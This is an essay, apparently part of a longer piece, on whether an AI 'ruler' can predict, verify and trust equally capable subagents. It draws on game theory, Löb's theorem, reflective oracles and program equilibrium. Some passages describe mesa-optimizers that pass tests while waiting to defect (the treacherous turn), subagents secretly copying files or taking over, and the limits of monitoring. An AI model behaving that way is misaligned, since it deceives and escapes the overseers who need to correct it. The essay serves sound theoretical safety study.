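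The scoring table also shows that exact prediction can help a goalkeeper only a little. At equilibrium, about 80 per cent of kicks succeed. A goalkeeper who knew every kick in advance would still concede about 65 per cent, because a well-placed shot often beats a goalkeeper who dives the right way. If the kicker noticed and always shot to his natural side, his success rate would rise to 70 per cent.

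### The grain of truth

Footballers learn to mix over years of practice. Theorists have asked whether a player could instead learn an opponent's strategy by reasoning from its moves. In the standard Bayesian model, a player starts with a list of strategies the opponent might be following and gives each a probability. After every round, the player shifts probability towards the strategies that best predicted the opponent's move. Suppose Even gives a probability of one in a thousand to "Odd always shows heads" and the rest to "Odd tosses a fair coin". Each head doubles the odds in favour of "always heads", so its probability rises to about 51 per cent after ten heads in a row and 99.9 per cent after twenty. If Even had left "always heads" off the list, Even would never give it any probability, however many heads Odd showed.

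Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that this kind of learning works in repeated games if each player's initial beliefs contain a *grain of truth*, meaning they give some probability, however small, to the opponent's actual strategy. If the players also choose the best reply to their beliefs, they learn to predict each other and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

In this theorem, predicting an opponent means assigning the right probabilities to their moves. A player who faces a fair coin learns that it is fair but still guesses half the tosses wrong. The theorem is therefore compatible with the proof that Even and Odd cannot both work out which side the other's coin will show and act on that knowledge.

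*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small case in which the condition holds. Two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each earns more by defecting whatever the other does, although both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Each believes that the other follows a rule of the form "cooperate until round *t* or until I see a defection, then defect for ever", where *t* may be any number or never. The best reply to any such belief is another rule of the same form, so each player's real strategy is among those the other considers possible. They end up either cooperating for ever or both defecting from some round onwards. If the players also consider tit for tat possible, a strategy that repeats the opponent's last move, the best reply is no longer among the strategies they consider.

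Leike and colleagues describe this problem as typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environment it is learning about. When the environment is another agent of the same kind, each would have to be more powerful than the other.

### Why rational players miss the truth

John Nachbar argued in papers from 1997 onwards that in games like matching pennies it is hard to find any plausible set of beliefs that contains the players' own best replies. Foster and Young illustrate his point in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001). Suppose each player believes that the other is tossing a coin with some fixed bias and tries to learn the bias. If Even starts with no opinion about the bias and Odd shows six heads in ten rounds, Even would estimate the chance of heads at 7/12 and so would show heads in the next round for certain. After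 a few more tails from Odd, Even would show tails for certain. Odd reasons in the same way, so neither player ever tosses a biased coin, and each player's beliefs about the other rule out the way they both actually play.

Foster and Young then prove a more general result that does not depend on what the players believe or how they learn. In their example, *A* and *B* play matching pennies for treats. If both coins show heads, *B* buys *A* an ice cream, and if both show tails, *B* buys *A* a milkshake. If the coins differ, *A* buys *B* a coke or a bag of crisps, depending on who showed heads. Each player knows how much he likes each treat, but not how much the other likes it. The argument that follows is for players who care only about the next round.

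1. If both players intend to show a definite coin, they cannot both have forecast this correctly, since one wants a match and the other a mismatch.
2. So if both forecasts are good, at least one player must be about to choose at random. A strictly rational player does this only when heads and tails are exactly equally attractive, given his forecast.
3. His forecast depends on his initial beliefs and on the coins shown so far. After ten rounds there are about a million possible histories, and so at most a million possible forecasts.
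4. His liking for each treat can be any number within a range. The probability that it exactly balances one of a million forecasts is zero.
5. So in any given round, at least one player is forecasting badly.

The theorem extends this to players who look ahead. It shows that, in a class of repeated games where each player's payoffs are changed slightly at random before play begins, at least one player's forecasting errors never shrink to zero. In a manuscript version of the paper, at least one player forecasts badly in almost every period, while the published abstract claims only that this happens "a positive fraction of the time".

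The proof's second step is the most fragile because it relies on a strictly rational player preferring heads even if it is better by only a trillionth of a penny. A player who did not care about such small differences could toss a coin instead, and the proof would fail. The proof also depends on the players' uncertainty about payoffs. When the prize is always one dollar, both players can calculate the equilibrium and predict each other's probabilities perfectly. Setting its subagents' rewards does not necessarily put a ruler in this easier position, because a subagent's disloyalty comes from aims that the ruler did not set and may not know.

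A player who forecasts badly does not have to lose. *A* can calculate, from his own payoffs alone, a mixture of heads and tails that guarantees him a certain average payoff whatever *B* does. Foster and Young also point out that the players' behaviour can look regular to an outside observer. If both players of ordinary matching pennies reply to the other's past frequency of heads, the long-run frequencies settle at one half, although neither player ever learns what the other will do next.

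### Oracles that can answer questions about themselves

Leike and colleagues wanted a large set of strategies that would contain the best replies to beliefs about the set. They constructed it using a *reflective oracle*, which Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that gives a program answers it could not compute itself. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does program *T*, on input *x*, output 1 with a probability greater than *p*?" *T* may consult the same oracle while it runs, so the oracle's answers have to be consistent with what programs do after receiving them.

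Such an oracle avoids the contradiction in the diagonal argument because its definition lets it answer at random when the probability is exactly *p*. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program is more likely to output 1 or 0, and then outputs whichever the oracle called less likely. Here *p* is ½, and either definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle gives each answer half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, which is the case where random answers are allowed. Odd also randomises in matching pennies, to keep Even from predicting its choice.

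Leike and colleagues consider every strategy that a program with access to the oracle can follow. They prove that the best reply to beliefs about all these strategies is also one of them. Two equally powerful players can therefore each include the other's strategy among those they consider possible. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then applies to them, provided that both are Bayesian and know which game they are playing.

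If the players do not know the game, they can get stuck. In one example, two Bayesians play matching pennies without knowing the rules. The player who wants a match repeats heads, heads, tails for ever, and the other shows heads every time. The second player wins only a third of the rounds and could win two thirds by always showing tails. He never tries it because he initially believes that any departure from heads would probably leave him with nothing from then on, and by always showing heads he never sees evidence against this belief. Players who use *Thompson sampling* do not get stuck in this way. Each picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true, so they keep trying things they think are unlikely to work. Leike and colleagues prove that these players converge to approximate equilibrium in any game a computer could run.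 *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) develops the construction further and uses it to build an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future policy.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) also starts from self-prediction. Traditional theories place an agent outside its environment, but the agents in this theoretical paper assign probabilities to whole universes that include themselves, so they predict their own actions along with everything else. They begin with a *Solomonoff prior*, which covers every universe that a program could generate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. With a reflective oracle, the prior also covers universes that contain other agents of the same kind. The agents then have a grain of truth, and their predictions of each other are consistent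 however many levels of "I think that you think" they involve. In the long run, each agent acts almost optimally given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are to it.

No physical machine could run either theory as written. The players of Leike and colleagues need exact answers from an oracle that no program can compute, and they weigh infinitely many strategies before each move. The agents of Meulemans and colleagues need such an oracle and the Solomonoff prior, which is also uncomputable. Both theories ignore the time the agents spend thinking. Leike and colleagues do prove that a reflective oracle is *limit computable*, which means that a program can produce provisional answers, revising them when they prove inconsistent, and each answer eventually stops changing. But nobody can tell from the answers so far whether they will change again, and the theorems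 do not cover two players who have both stopped the calculation early.

Even so, the construction rules out one reading of the fourth premise, because two equals can each have correct probabilities for everything the other might do without contradiction. It remains open whether real machines with limited resources can get close to this, and Foster and Young's theorem suggests that watching each other's moves will not always be enough.

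### How much cleverer the ruler must be

It may be enough for a ruler to predict better than its subagents do. Someone who has to predict from behaviour may lack a good method, enough memory or enough data, and theorists have studied each of these problems separately.

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, asked how complex a predictor has to be if it has unlimited time and data. He used Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes the predictor or generates the sequence. For every predictor there is a sequence of 0s and 1s that it gets wrong at every step, because each digit is the opposite of what the predictor forecasts after seeing the earlier digits. A program that generates this sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a few extra instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. A predictor that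 can learn every sequence up to complexity *n* must therefore have a complexity of about *n* or more. Legg also proved that a complexity only slightly above *n* is enough. On this measure, the ruler has to be at least as complex as its most complex subagent, but it does not have to be much more complex.

But it will need a lot of computing time. Legg describes a short, simple predictor that eventually learns any sequence whose *n*th digit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute. It runs every program up to *n* bits long for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and follows the first one that fits the digits so far. By the hundredth digit, it would be running about 2¹⁰¹ programs for up to 2¹⁰¹ steps each, which could total more than 10⁶⁰ steps.

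Legg's unpredictable sequence is also a special case, because its generator contains the predictor it defeats. A subagent without access to the predictor's source code could have such a generator only through luck or a leak. The ruler therefore has good reason to keep its prediction methods secret, even from parts it has no cause to suspect.

In 1993, Elchanan Ben-Porath studied repeated zero-sum games between players with different amounts of memory. Each player secretly chooses, possibly at random, a finite automaton to play for it. This is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. In each round, the automaton shows heads or tails according to its current state, then changes state depending on what the opponent showed. Ben-Porath proved that the player with the larger automaton gains almost no advantage from its size unless it has exponentially more states than the other.

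A simple case shows why Even may need exponentially more states than Odd. Odd tosses 1,000 coins and builds the results into a ring of 1,000 states, which it cycles through for ever. If Even could record the first 1,000 results, it would win every round after that. But an automaton needs a different state for each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible records. A memory of 1,000 bits is enough to provide that many states, and a single photograph takes up far more. Odd needs only about ten bits to keep track of its place in the ring, because the pattern is part of its fixed construction, while Even needs enough working memory to store the whole pattern. A ruler with much more memory than its subagent can do this easily if the subagent repeats itself, but no amount of memory will help if the subagent tosses a real coin each time.

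More intelligence cannot make up for missing data. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what observers who have watched an AI in one environment can infer about its decisions in a new one. They assume that the AI chooses whatever its internal model of the world recommends, and that this model is accurate about the effects of its decisions in the first environment. They call the AI *weakly predictable* if the observers can rule out at least one decision in the new environment, and *strongly predictable* if they can rule out all but one.

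Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, *A* and *B*. Out of every ten patients, four have good blood pressure. Treatment *B* works for all four of them and *A* for only two. Doctors now want to use the AI for patients who take a second drug, which gives everyone good blood pressure. Nobody has seen how the other six would respond to either treatment with good blood pressure, and observers cannot tell from the AI's past behaviour what its model implies about them. The model could have *A* working for all six and *B* for none, the reverse, or anything in between. The average advantage of *B* over *A* in the AI's model could therefore be anything from (2 − 6)/10 = −0.4 to (2 + 6)/10 = 0.8. Since it could be negative or positive, the observers cannot rule out either treatment.

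Bellot and colleagues prove that the bounds are exact. If their test does not rule out a decision, some model of the world fits everything the observers have seen and makes that decision the best one. This holds even for an observer with infinite computing power. The ranges narrow as the new condition becomes more common in the old data, so a ruler can predict its parts better by watching them under more varied conditions. Even weak predictions can be useful, because keeping a subagent safe may only require knowing that it will not take one particular action. But the observers in this theory can see what the AI is trying to maximise, so a ruler that is wrong about a subagent's aims could not rely on the bounds.

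### Winning without predicting

All these limits apply to prediction, and in some contests the better player wins without much of it. Chess players measure their strength with Elo ratings. A player who is rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. With a lead of 400 points the expected score is 10/11, or about 0.91. The stronger player can thus expect about 91 points from a hundred games, although the opponent's individual moves will keep surprising him.

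Chess allows this because both players see the whole board and move in turn, so a move can be strong whatever the reply. The same is true of Go and draughts, and of many struggles in which one side can openly build up an advantage, such as more territory or industrial capacity. Matching pennies offers no such advantage, since neither heads nor tails is better except against a particular choice by the opponent. Penalty kicks fall in between, because a more accurate kicker has higher numbers in the scoring table and scores more often in equilibrium, but both players remain as unpredictable as before. Poker also rewards skill of this kind, but part of the skill is hiding one's cards, which requires players to randomise.

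A ruler may face either sort of contest with its disloyal parts. A subagent that wants to copy one file unnoticed is playing something like matching pennies, and the ruler's greater intelligence may help little until the ruler changes the stakes or how often it checks. Taking over the system is more like chess, because the subagent has to gather resources over many moves and the ruler can respond to each one. Greater intelligence helps a great deal there, but equals would each have an expected score of ½. Even a lead of 400 Elo points is not very safe for a ruler that cannot survive a single defeat, since it would lose about one contest in eleven if there were no draws. To reduce that to one in a million, the ruler would need a lead of 2,400 points, assuming the Elo formula still holds across so wide a gap.

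## An agent that must trust a part as able as itself

Unlike a chess player or a goalkeeper, a ruler usually builds its own parts, so it can try to build only loyal ones. But it delegates problems that it lacks the time or knowledge to solve itself. It therefore cannot follow a part's reasoning step by step, and must decide in advance whether to trust the result. Tivy assumes in the first premise that a large mind has to delegate to capable parts, so the terms on which it can delegate matter.

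### Parts that nobody designed

Demski and Garrabrant use the name *subsystem alignment* for the problem of building one agent out of parts that do not work against it or each other. Even a sensible division of labour can lead to conflict. An agent that builds houses might give one part the job of building stairs. A part that cares only about stairs will want more of them than any house needs, but a part that cares about whole houses is a second house-builder, and the agent has saved no work. The part also has to report its progress, so an order to build good stairs can become an incentive to convince the rest of the system that the stairs are good.

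A careful designer might avoid these conflicts in parts it plans itself, but it has less control over parts it finds by search. To get a translation program, for example, engineers now have a computer search a vast range of possible programs for one that scores well on examples, instead of writing one by hand. If the problem is hard and the search powerful, the program it finds may itself search for ways to reach some target. Demski and Garrabrant call the original search the *base optimizer* and the program it finds a *mesa-optimizer*, "mesa" being the opposite of "meta". Evan Hubinger and colleagues described the danger in detail in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019).

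The two optimizers can have different targets. A mesa-optimizer has to simplify the problem, because repeating the whole search would gain nothing. It will therefore tend to pursue a simpler goal that correlated with good scores. A search for a good pizza-maker might produce a program whose goal is to knead dough. Evolution selected for reproduction and produced people, who want many other things. Some of them now understand evolution well enough to manipulate it.

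The difference may stay hidden during testing. A mesa-optimizer that understands the selection process has a reason to score well just to survive it, while looking for signs that the tests are over. Bostrom calls the later change in behaviour a *treacherous turn*. The designer could fake the end of testing and see what the program does. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that this would be enough, because learning methods are designed to produce good average behaviour, and a treacherous program needs to misbehave only once, when it can do the most harm.

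They use a simple example to show how little a ruler can learn by watching alone. Suppose a program must never print 0, and the ruler can see only its output. Some programs print 1 for a very long time and then print 0. To be certain about a program of length *n*, the ruler would have to wait as long as any program of that length can take to print its first 0. This waiting time is a version of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any function a program can compute. The best-known version counts the steps of very simple computers called Turing machines. For machines with five internal states, the longest run that ever ends takes 47,176,870 steps. For six states, the number is too large to write out in digits.

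A ruler can avoid the long wait by resetting the part. If the ruler restores the program to its starting state after every million steps and always gives it the same input, one loyal run of a million steps shows that every later run will be loyal too. But this doesn't work for a part that has to learn from experience, because each reset erases what it has learned.

Demski and Garrabrant conclude that an agent with intelligent parts should not rely on outsmarting them unless it has strong reason to think it always can. This is close to Tivy's view of the danger, but they offer it as advice to designers. A design that follows this advice needs another basis for trusting the agent's parts, most obviously proof.

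### Löb's theorem

A programmer can prove that a system will never send a payment above $100, because the rule is simple and the enclosing program enforces it. It is harder for the ruler to prove how a part that reasons for itself will behave, because the proof has to cover conclusions the part has not yet reached.

Let *T* be a formal system, a set of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. *T* ⊢ *φ* means that *T* proves the sentence *φ*, and □*φ* is a sentence of arithmetic stating that a proof of *φ* in *T* exists. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, explains that *T* ⊢ *φ* is a claim about *T* made from outside, while □*φ* is a sentence that can appear in *T*'s own proofs.

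The sentence □*φ* → *φ* means that if *T* can prove *φ*, then *φ* is true. Anyone who trusts *T* would accept it for every *φ*. But Martin Löb proved in 1955 that *T* itself can prove it only when *T* can already prove *φ*:

if *T* ⊢ □*φ* → *φ*, then *T* ⊢ *φ*.

The proof uses a sentence *S* that refers to itself, much as a quine does. *S* is equivalent to "if *T* can prove *S*, then *φ*", written □*S* → *φ*.

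1. Assume that *T* ⊢ □*φ* → *φ*.
2. Suppose for a moment that *T* could prove *S*. Checking a proof is mechanical, so *T* could also prove □*S*. From *S* and □*S* together, it could prove *φ*.
3. *T* can follow the reasoning of step 2 itself, so *T* ⊢ □*S* → □*φ*.
4. Steps 1 and 3 together give *T* ⊢ □*S* → *φ*.
5. But □*S* → *φ* is equivalent to *S*, so *T* ⊢ *S*.
6. Since *T* proves *S*, it also proves □*S*. By step 4, *T* ⊢ *φ*.

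If *φ* is the false sentence 0 = 1, then □*φ* → *φ* amounts to the claim that *T* cannot prove 0 = 1, i.e. that *T* is consistent. So if *T* proves its own consistency, it also proves 0 = 1. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. By his first theorem, any consistent system of this kind has some sentence of arithmetic that it can neither prove nor disprove.

### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out what this means for delegation in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Suppose a ruler acts only on what it can prove in *T*. It builds a part that also reasons in *T* and acts only after proving that the action is safe. The ruler wants to prove beforehand that whatever the part does will be safe.

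From the part's code, the ruler can prove that if the part takes action *b*, then *T* proves "*b* is safe". To conclude that *b* is safe, the ruler must also prove □(*b* is safe) → (*b* is safe). By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only if it can already prove that *b* is safe. If the part may choose among a million actions, the ruler can approve the arrangement only by finding a separate safety proof for each one, so delegating the choice would save it no work.

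The ruler can avoid this problem by reasoning in a stronger system, *T*⁺, which adds every sentence □*φ* → *φ* to *T* as an axiom. It can then accept every proof that the part finds in *T*. The part cannot do the same for another part that reasons in *T*, so any part it builds would have to reason in a weaker system. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) summarises the result as showing that an agent can prove a successor's theory consistent only if that theory is weaker than its own. A ruler that starts with ten layers of such axioms could approve ten generations of successors.

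This is a serious loss for a chain of successors. It matters less to a ruler with many subordinates, because the ruler needs only one generation of them. A ruler that reasons in *T*⁺ can approve any number of parts that reason in *T*, and those parts can match its compute budget and its skill at everything except judging the soundness of *T*. The obstacle concerns equality of axioms, while Tivy's argument seemed to involve other kinds of equality.

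Even in a long chain of agents, deductive power may not have to fall to nothing. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave two constructions of an endless sequence of agents. In both, each agent can justify activating the next, and no agent's deductive power falls below a level fixed at the start.

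A ruler can also ask the part for its proof that *b* is safe and check each line in *T*, so that it does not have to trust the part. Weaver mentions a similar solution, in which the second agent is not allowed to act and only helps by finding theorems. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, but the ruler must do it before every action, and a computation spread over parts that may lie needs checks that take less computation.

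The obstacle also has little to do with disloyalty, because it would arise even if the part were an exact copy of the ruler, with the same aims and no wish to deceive. Weaver points out that an agent in this position cannot confirm that its own reasoning is sound even before it changes anything. If that inability were enough to make a part uncontrollable, no reasoner could control itself either.

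The problem also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which much of game theory and computer science relies on, become inconsistent once agents can form sentences that refer to themselves. It proposes two weaker logics that avoid the contradiction.

### Trusting without following

An agent achieves *Vingean reflection* if it can trust a future self or successor to apply its intelligence to the agent's goals, without being able to predict exactly what it will do. Benya Fallenstein and Nate Soares described the idea in 2015, and it is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate it with a drive to a new city, which you can plan without planning each turn of the wheel because you trust yourself to manage the details when you get there. Vingean reflection is by definition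 a form of control without exact prediction, whereas Tivy's third premise ties the two together.

A theory of such trust can fail by allowing too much of it. Suppose an agent must eventually press a button but can choose the day. Today it reasons that tomorrow's self will make sure the button gets pressed, so it need not press it now. Tomorrow's self reasons the same way, and the agent never presses the button. Researchers call this the procrastination paradox. A successful theory has to avoid it without hitting the Löbian obstacle, and the results that Demski and Garrabrant knew of in 2019 covered only limited kinds of agent, such as those that accept any outcome above a fixed threshold.

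More recent work replaces proof with probability. Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this with what it calls sketches of theorems. It defines one agent as trusting another if the first would not prefer to modify the second when given the chance. The two can be the same agent at different times.

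Their agents follow Wei Dai's *updateless decision theory*, which recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before it knew its situation. In one version, the agent starts by choosing a policy that covers every situation. If the outcome depends only on what the agent does and not on how it thinks, such an agent never gains by modifying itself. Demski and colleagues find this theorem unsatisfying because a single calculation decides everything, so the theorem involves no trust between separate decisions.

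In a more realistic version, the agent makes each decision when it arises, which can go wrong even if all the decisions serve the same aim. Suppose somebody asks an agent twice to press a red or a green button, wiping its memory of the first choice but telling it which attempt this is. It earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other attempt, it does better to press red on this one too, so it can end up with $5 instead of $10. Tivy thinks that branches of a state may clash even when they agree on ultimate values. The agent's two choices also share a goal, but it could have avoided the bad outcome simply by settling on green beforehand.

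Demski and colleagues assume that no such traps exist, then prove that the agent does not gain by modifying its later decisions. The agent does not have to know what those decisions will be, only that the same decision rule will produce them, so this is Vingean trust. But the theorem allows each modification to change only one response. It also requires the agent to estimate the value of its best later choice at least as highly as if it had already worked out what that choice was. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. The theorem also covers only an agent's own later decisions, which serve the same goals, so it gives a ruler no assurance about a part with different goals.

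*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, deals with the uncertainty of an agent that has not finished thinking. The usual argument for following the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is bound to lose money. But a bookmaker who has done more calculation can always win money from you, for example by working out a remote digit of π before offering a bet on it. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require only that a reasoner's probabilities leave no opening that a bettor with limited computing power could exploit for unlimited gain.

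A reasoner of this kind comes to trust its own later opinions. On the supposition that more thought will lead it to give a claim a probability above 90 per cent, it already gives the claim a probability of about 90 per cent or more. This is a probabilistic counterpart of □*φ* → *φ*, and it avoids Löb's theorem because it holds only approximately and in the long run. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) suggests something similar for methods that estimate a quantity from incomplete arguments. Evidence that a good argument exists could shift the estimate before anyone finds the argument. Löb's theorem does not seem to prevent this, because a later argument may always overturn the estimate.

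Logical induction does not remove every difficulty. Demski and colleagues note that such a reasoner's early beliefs can be almost anything. They also note that, at any moment, a sentence listing all the reasoner's current probabilities would be far longer than any sentence to which it has yet assigned a probability. So it has no opinion on the complete state of its own beliefs, although it can hold accurate opinions about particular ones. In this sense, Tivy is right to doubt whether a system can fully model itself. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modification that extends the reasoner's probabilities to such long sentences, but Demski and colleagues still lack a theorem about trust for agents of this kind.

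Two works from 2026 start from the same limits. *The Self-Improvement Problem* uses Kleene's recursion theorem to study when an agent can verify a proposed change to itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* assumes that an AI cannot fully certify a successor and aims instead for approximate trust over a limited period. That may be enough for a ruler that can renew its trust before the period ends.

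### Alexander's ranking of knowing agents

In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, Alexander (2019) proves that any agent knowing certain things about another must be the more intelligent of the two. This is the most direct mathematical support for Tivy's fourth premise.

Alexander's measure of intelligence uses *ordinals*, numbers that continue the counting sequence beyond infinity. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after 0, 1, 2 and so on. It is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω + ω, usually written ω·2. Alexander represents ordinals by programs that print other programs. Each program stands for the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal represented by the programs it prints.

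| What the program prints | Ordinal it stands for |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| The program for 0 | 1 |
| The programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on, for ever | ω |
| The program for ω | ω + 1 |

Alexander defines an agent's intelligence as the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal for which the agent knows a program. Getting further up this scale takes a talent for noticing and generalising patterns. Going from ω to ω + 1 is easy, but reaching ω·2 requires the idea of repeating that step for ever. Alexander conjectures that each such leap takes more intelligence than the one before.

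The agents are highly idealised. They do nothing but list truths forever, they never believe anything false, and they draw every logical consequence of what they know. A computer program could produce each agent's list. Each agent also knows that if everything a program prints stands for an ordinal, then the program does too.

Agent *A* *totally endorses* agent *B* if two conditions hold:

- *A* knows that *B* is truthful, meaning that *A* knows every sentence of the form "if *B* knows *φ*, then *φ*".
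- *A* knows codes for *B*. For any property that a number may have, *A* knows a program that lists exactly the numbers that *B* knows to have it.

Alexander's theorem is that if *A* totally endorses *B*, then *A* is more intelligent than *B*. *A* knows a program *n* that lists all the programs that *B* knows to stand for ordinals. *A* also knows that *B* is truthful, so *A* knows that everything on the list stands for an ordinal. By the basic fact about ordinals, *A* can conclude that *n* also stands for an ordinal. That ordinal is the smallest one greater than all those *B* knows, which is *B*'s intelligence. So *A* knows a program for *B*'s level of intelligence, and *A*'s own level must be higher.

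It follows that neither of two agents of equal intelligence, as Alexander measures it, can totally endorse the other. William Reinhardt had already shown that an agent cannot totally endorse itself. Alexander adds that there can be no endless chain of agents in which each totally endorses the next, because every descending sequence of ordinals ends. The endless sequences that Weaver reports must therefore fall short of total endorsement in some respect.

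This supports a precise version of the fourth premise, but that version is of little use to Tivy. Under the theorem, an agent cannot know both an equal's code and that the equal is truthful, but it might still know either one alone. An agent could therefore have an equal's complete program without knowing whether all the equal's conclusions are true. A ruler that suspects a part of lying already lacks that knowledge. The theorem cannot apply to a part that asserts falsehoods, since nobody can know that such a part is truthful.

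The proof also relies on *B*'s truthfulness only for statements about ordinals, so it gives a ruler no reason to doubt what an equal says about payments or files. A higher ordinal does not mean greater speed or skill, so a part with a lower ordinal than the ruler may still beat it at chess.

A ruler could even create an endless series of better and better parts without losing its lead. If its own level is ω·2, it can create parts at levels ω + 1, ω + 2, ω + 3 and so on, each more intelligent than the last but all less intelligent than the ruler. Alexander gives a similar example, in which a master agent designs better and better subagents but intentionally keeps them all less intelligent than itself.

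Alexander also applies the theorem to the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AIs design ever more intelligent AIs. A designer presumably knows its creation's code and makes sure that the creation believes no mathematical falsehoods. The designer would then totally endorse its creation, and so be more intelligent than its creation. Alexander calls this a reason for scepticism, but he suggests that two designers could get round it by each writing half of the new system and keeping their half secret, so that neither knows the whole code. A designer could also get round it by using machine learning to find a successor, because it would have the complete code but no proof that everything the successor concludes is true. The theorem then wouldn't limit the successor's intelligence, but the designer would need another reason to trust it.

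### Programs that cooperate by proof

Two equal programs can sometimes establish trust by reading each other's code. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other gets nothing. Ordinary players who cannot make binding agreements should both defect.

Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that this changes if the players submit programs that can read each other. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines a *program equilibrium* as a set of programs in which no player can do better by replacing only their own. In one such equilibrium, both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Each player earns 3. A player who switches to any other program earns at most 1, because the opponent's program then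 defects. But an extra space in one copy makes both programs defect.

Mihaly Barasz and colleagues found a more robust method in 2014. Their program, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a proof in *T* that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as *T* proves only truths, no opponent can defect while FairBot cooperates.

When FairBot plays against a copy of itself, each program's choice depends on a proof about the other's choice. Löb's theorem shows that they cooperate, although it may seem that they would simulate each other for ever, or both defect because neither finds a proof. Let *φ* be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".

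1. Suppose that *T* can prove *φ*. FairBot's search will then find the proof.
2. A FairBot that finds the proof cooperates, so *φ* is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 follow from FairBot's code, and *T* can carry out the reasoning itself. So *T* ⊢ □*φ* → *φ*.
4. By Löb's theorem, *T* ⊢ *φ*.
5. A proof of *φ* therefore exists. Both programs find it, and both cooperate.

This FairBot is impractical because it may search forever if no proof exists. Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies it to DupocBot(*k*), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", which considers only proofs of length *k* or less. Let *φ*ₖ be the sentence "DupocBot(*k*) cooperates with DupocBot(*k*)". If *φ*ₖ has a proof of length at most *k*, the program finds it and cooperates, so *φ*ₖ is true.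 The proof system can verify this implication for every *k*. Critch's theorem then implies that *φ*ₖ has a proof of length at most *k* whenever *k* is above a certain threshold, so two copies with a large enough limit will both cooperate.

The bounded theorem requires the proof system to confirm its own proofs efficiently. If *T* has a proof of some length, the proof that this proof exists must not be vastly longer. Critch assumed that the length grows at most in proportion to that of the original proof, while *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* shows that any polynomial bound is enough. The search for a proof is less efficient, because a program that tried every string of *k* binary digits would have to check about 2ᵏ of them, making it useless even for a *k* of a few hundred.

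Still, two copies of DupocBot are equals in every respect, and each correctly predicts what the other will do. This contradicts the fourth premise if that premise means that no agent can predict an equal's action exactly. It does not contradict the result for matching pennies, because neither copy is designed to act against the other's prediction.

In practice, reading an opponent's code has been difficult. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament in which programs received each other's source code. Analysing the code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. The organisers of a later tournament instead gave programs a safe way to simulate their opponents. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld showed how two programs can simulate each other without continuing forever. Each program cooperates without simulating with a small probability, say 5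 per cent, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 levels on average. The innermost program cooperates, and all the others copy it.

### From Gödel to factions

Tivy argues in Palladium that attempts to make AIs cooperate by reading each other's source code failed because of the limits of self-reflective proof. FairBot, which Barasz and colleagues published nine years before the essay, is a counterexample. Two copies of FairBot cooperate because of Löb's theorem, which Tivy lists among the obstacles.

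He also cites Gödel's theorems, the halting problem and Tarski's undefinability theorem. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) states that, by Tarski's theorem, no formula in the language of arithmetic picks out all and only the true sentences of that language. Like Rice's theorem, each of these results rules out only something completely general, and a ruler that must keep its parts from copying one file does not need that generality.

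The theorems also apply to systems that have no factions. A small program that checks proofs in arithmetic, running alone on one processor, cannot define truth for its own language, and the system in which it works cannot prove its own consistency. Nobody expects such a program to split into factions. If incompleteness does not divide it, something else must explain why larger systems divide. Tivy's better explanation is that specialised parts have different incentives, but Gödel's theorems have no bearing on how parts come to want different things.

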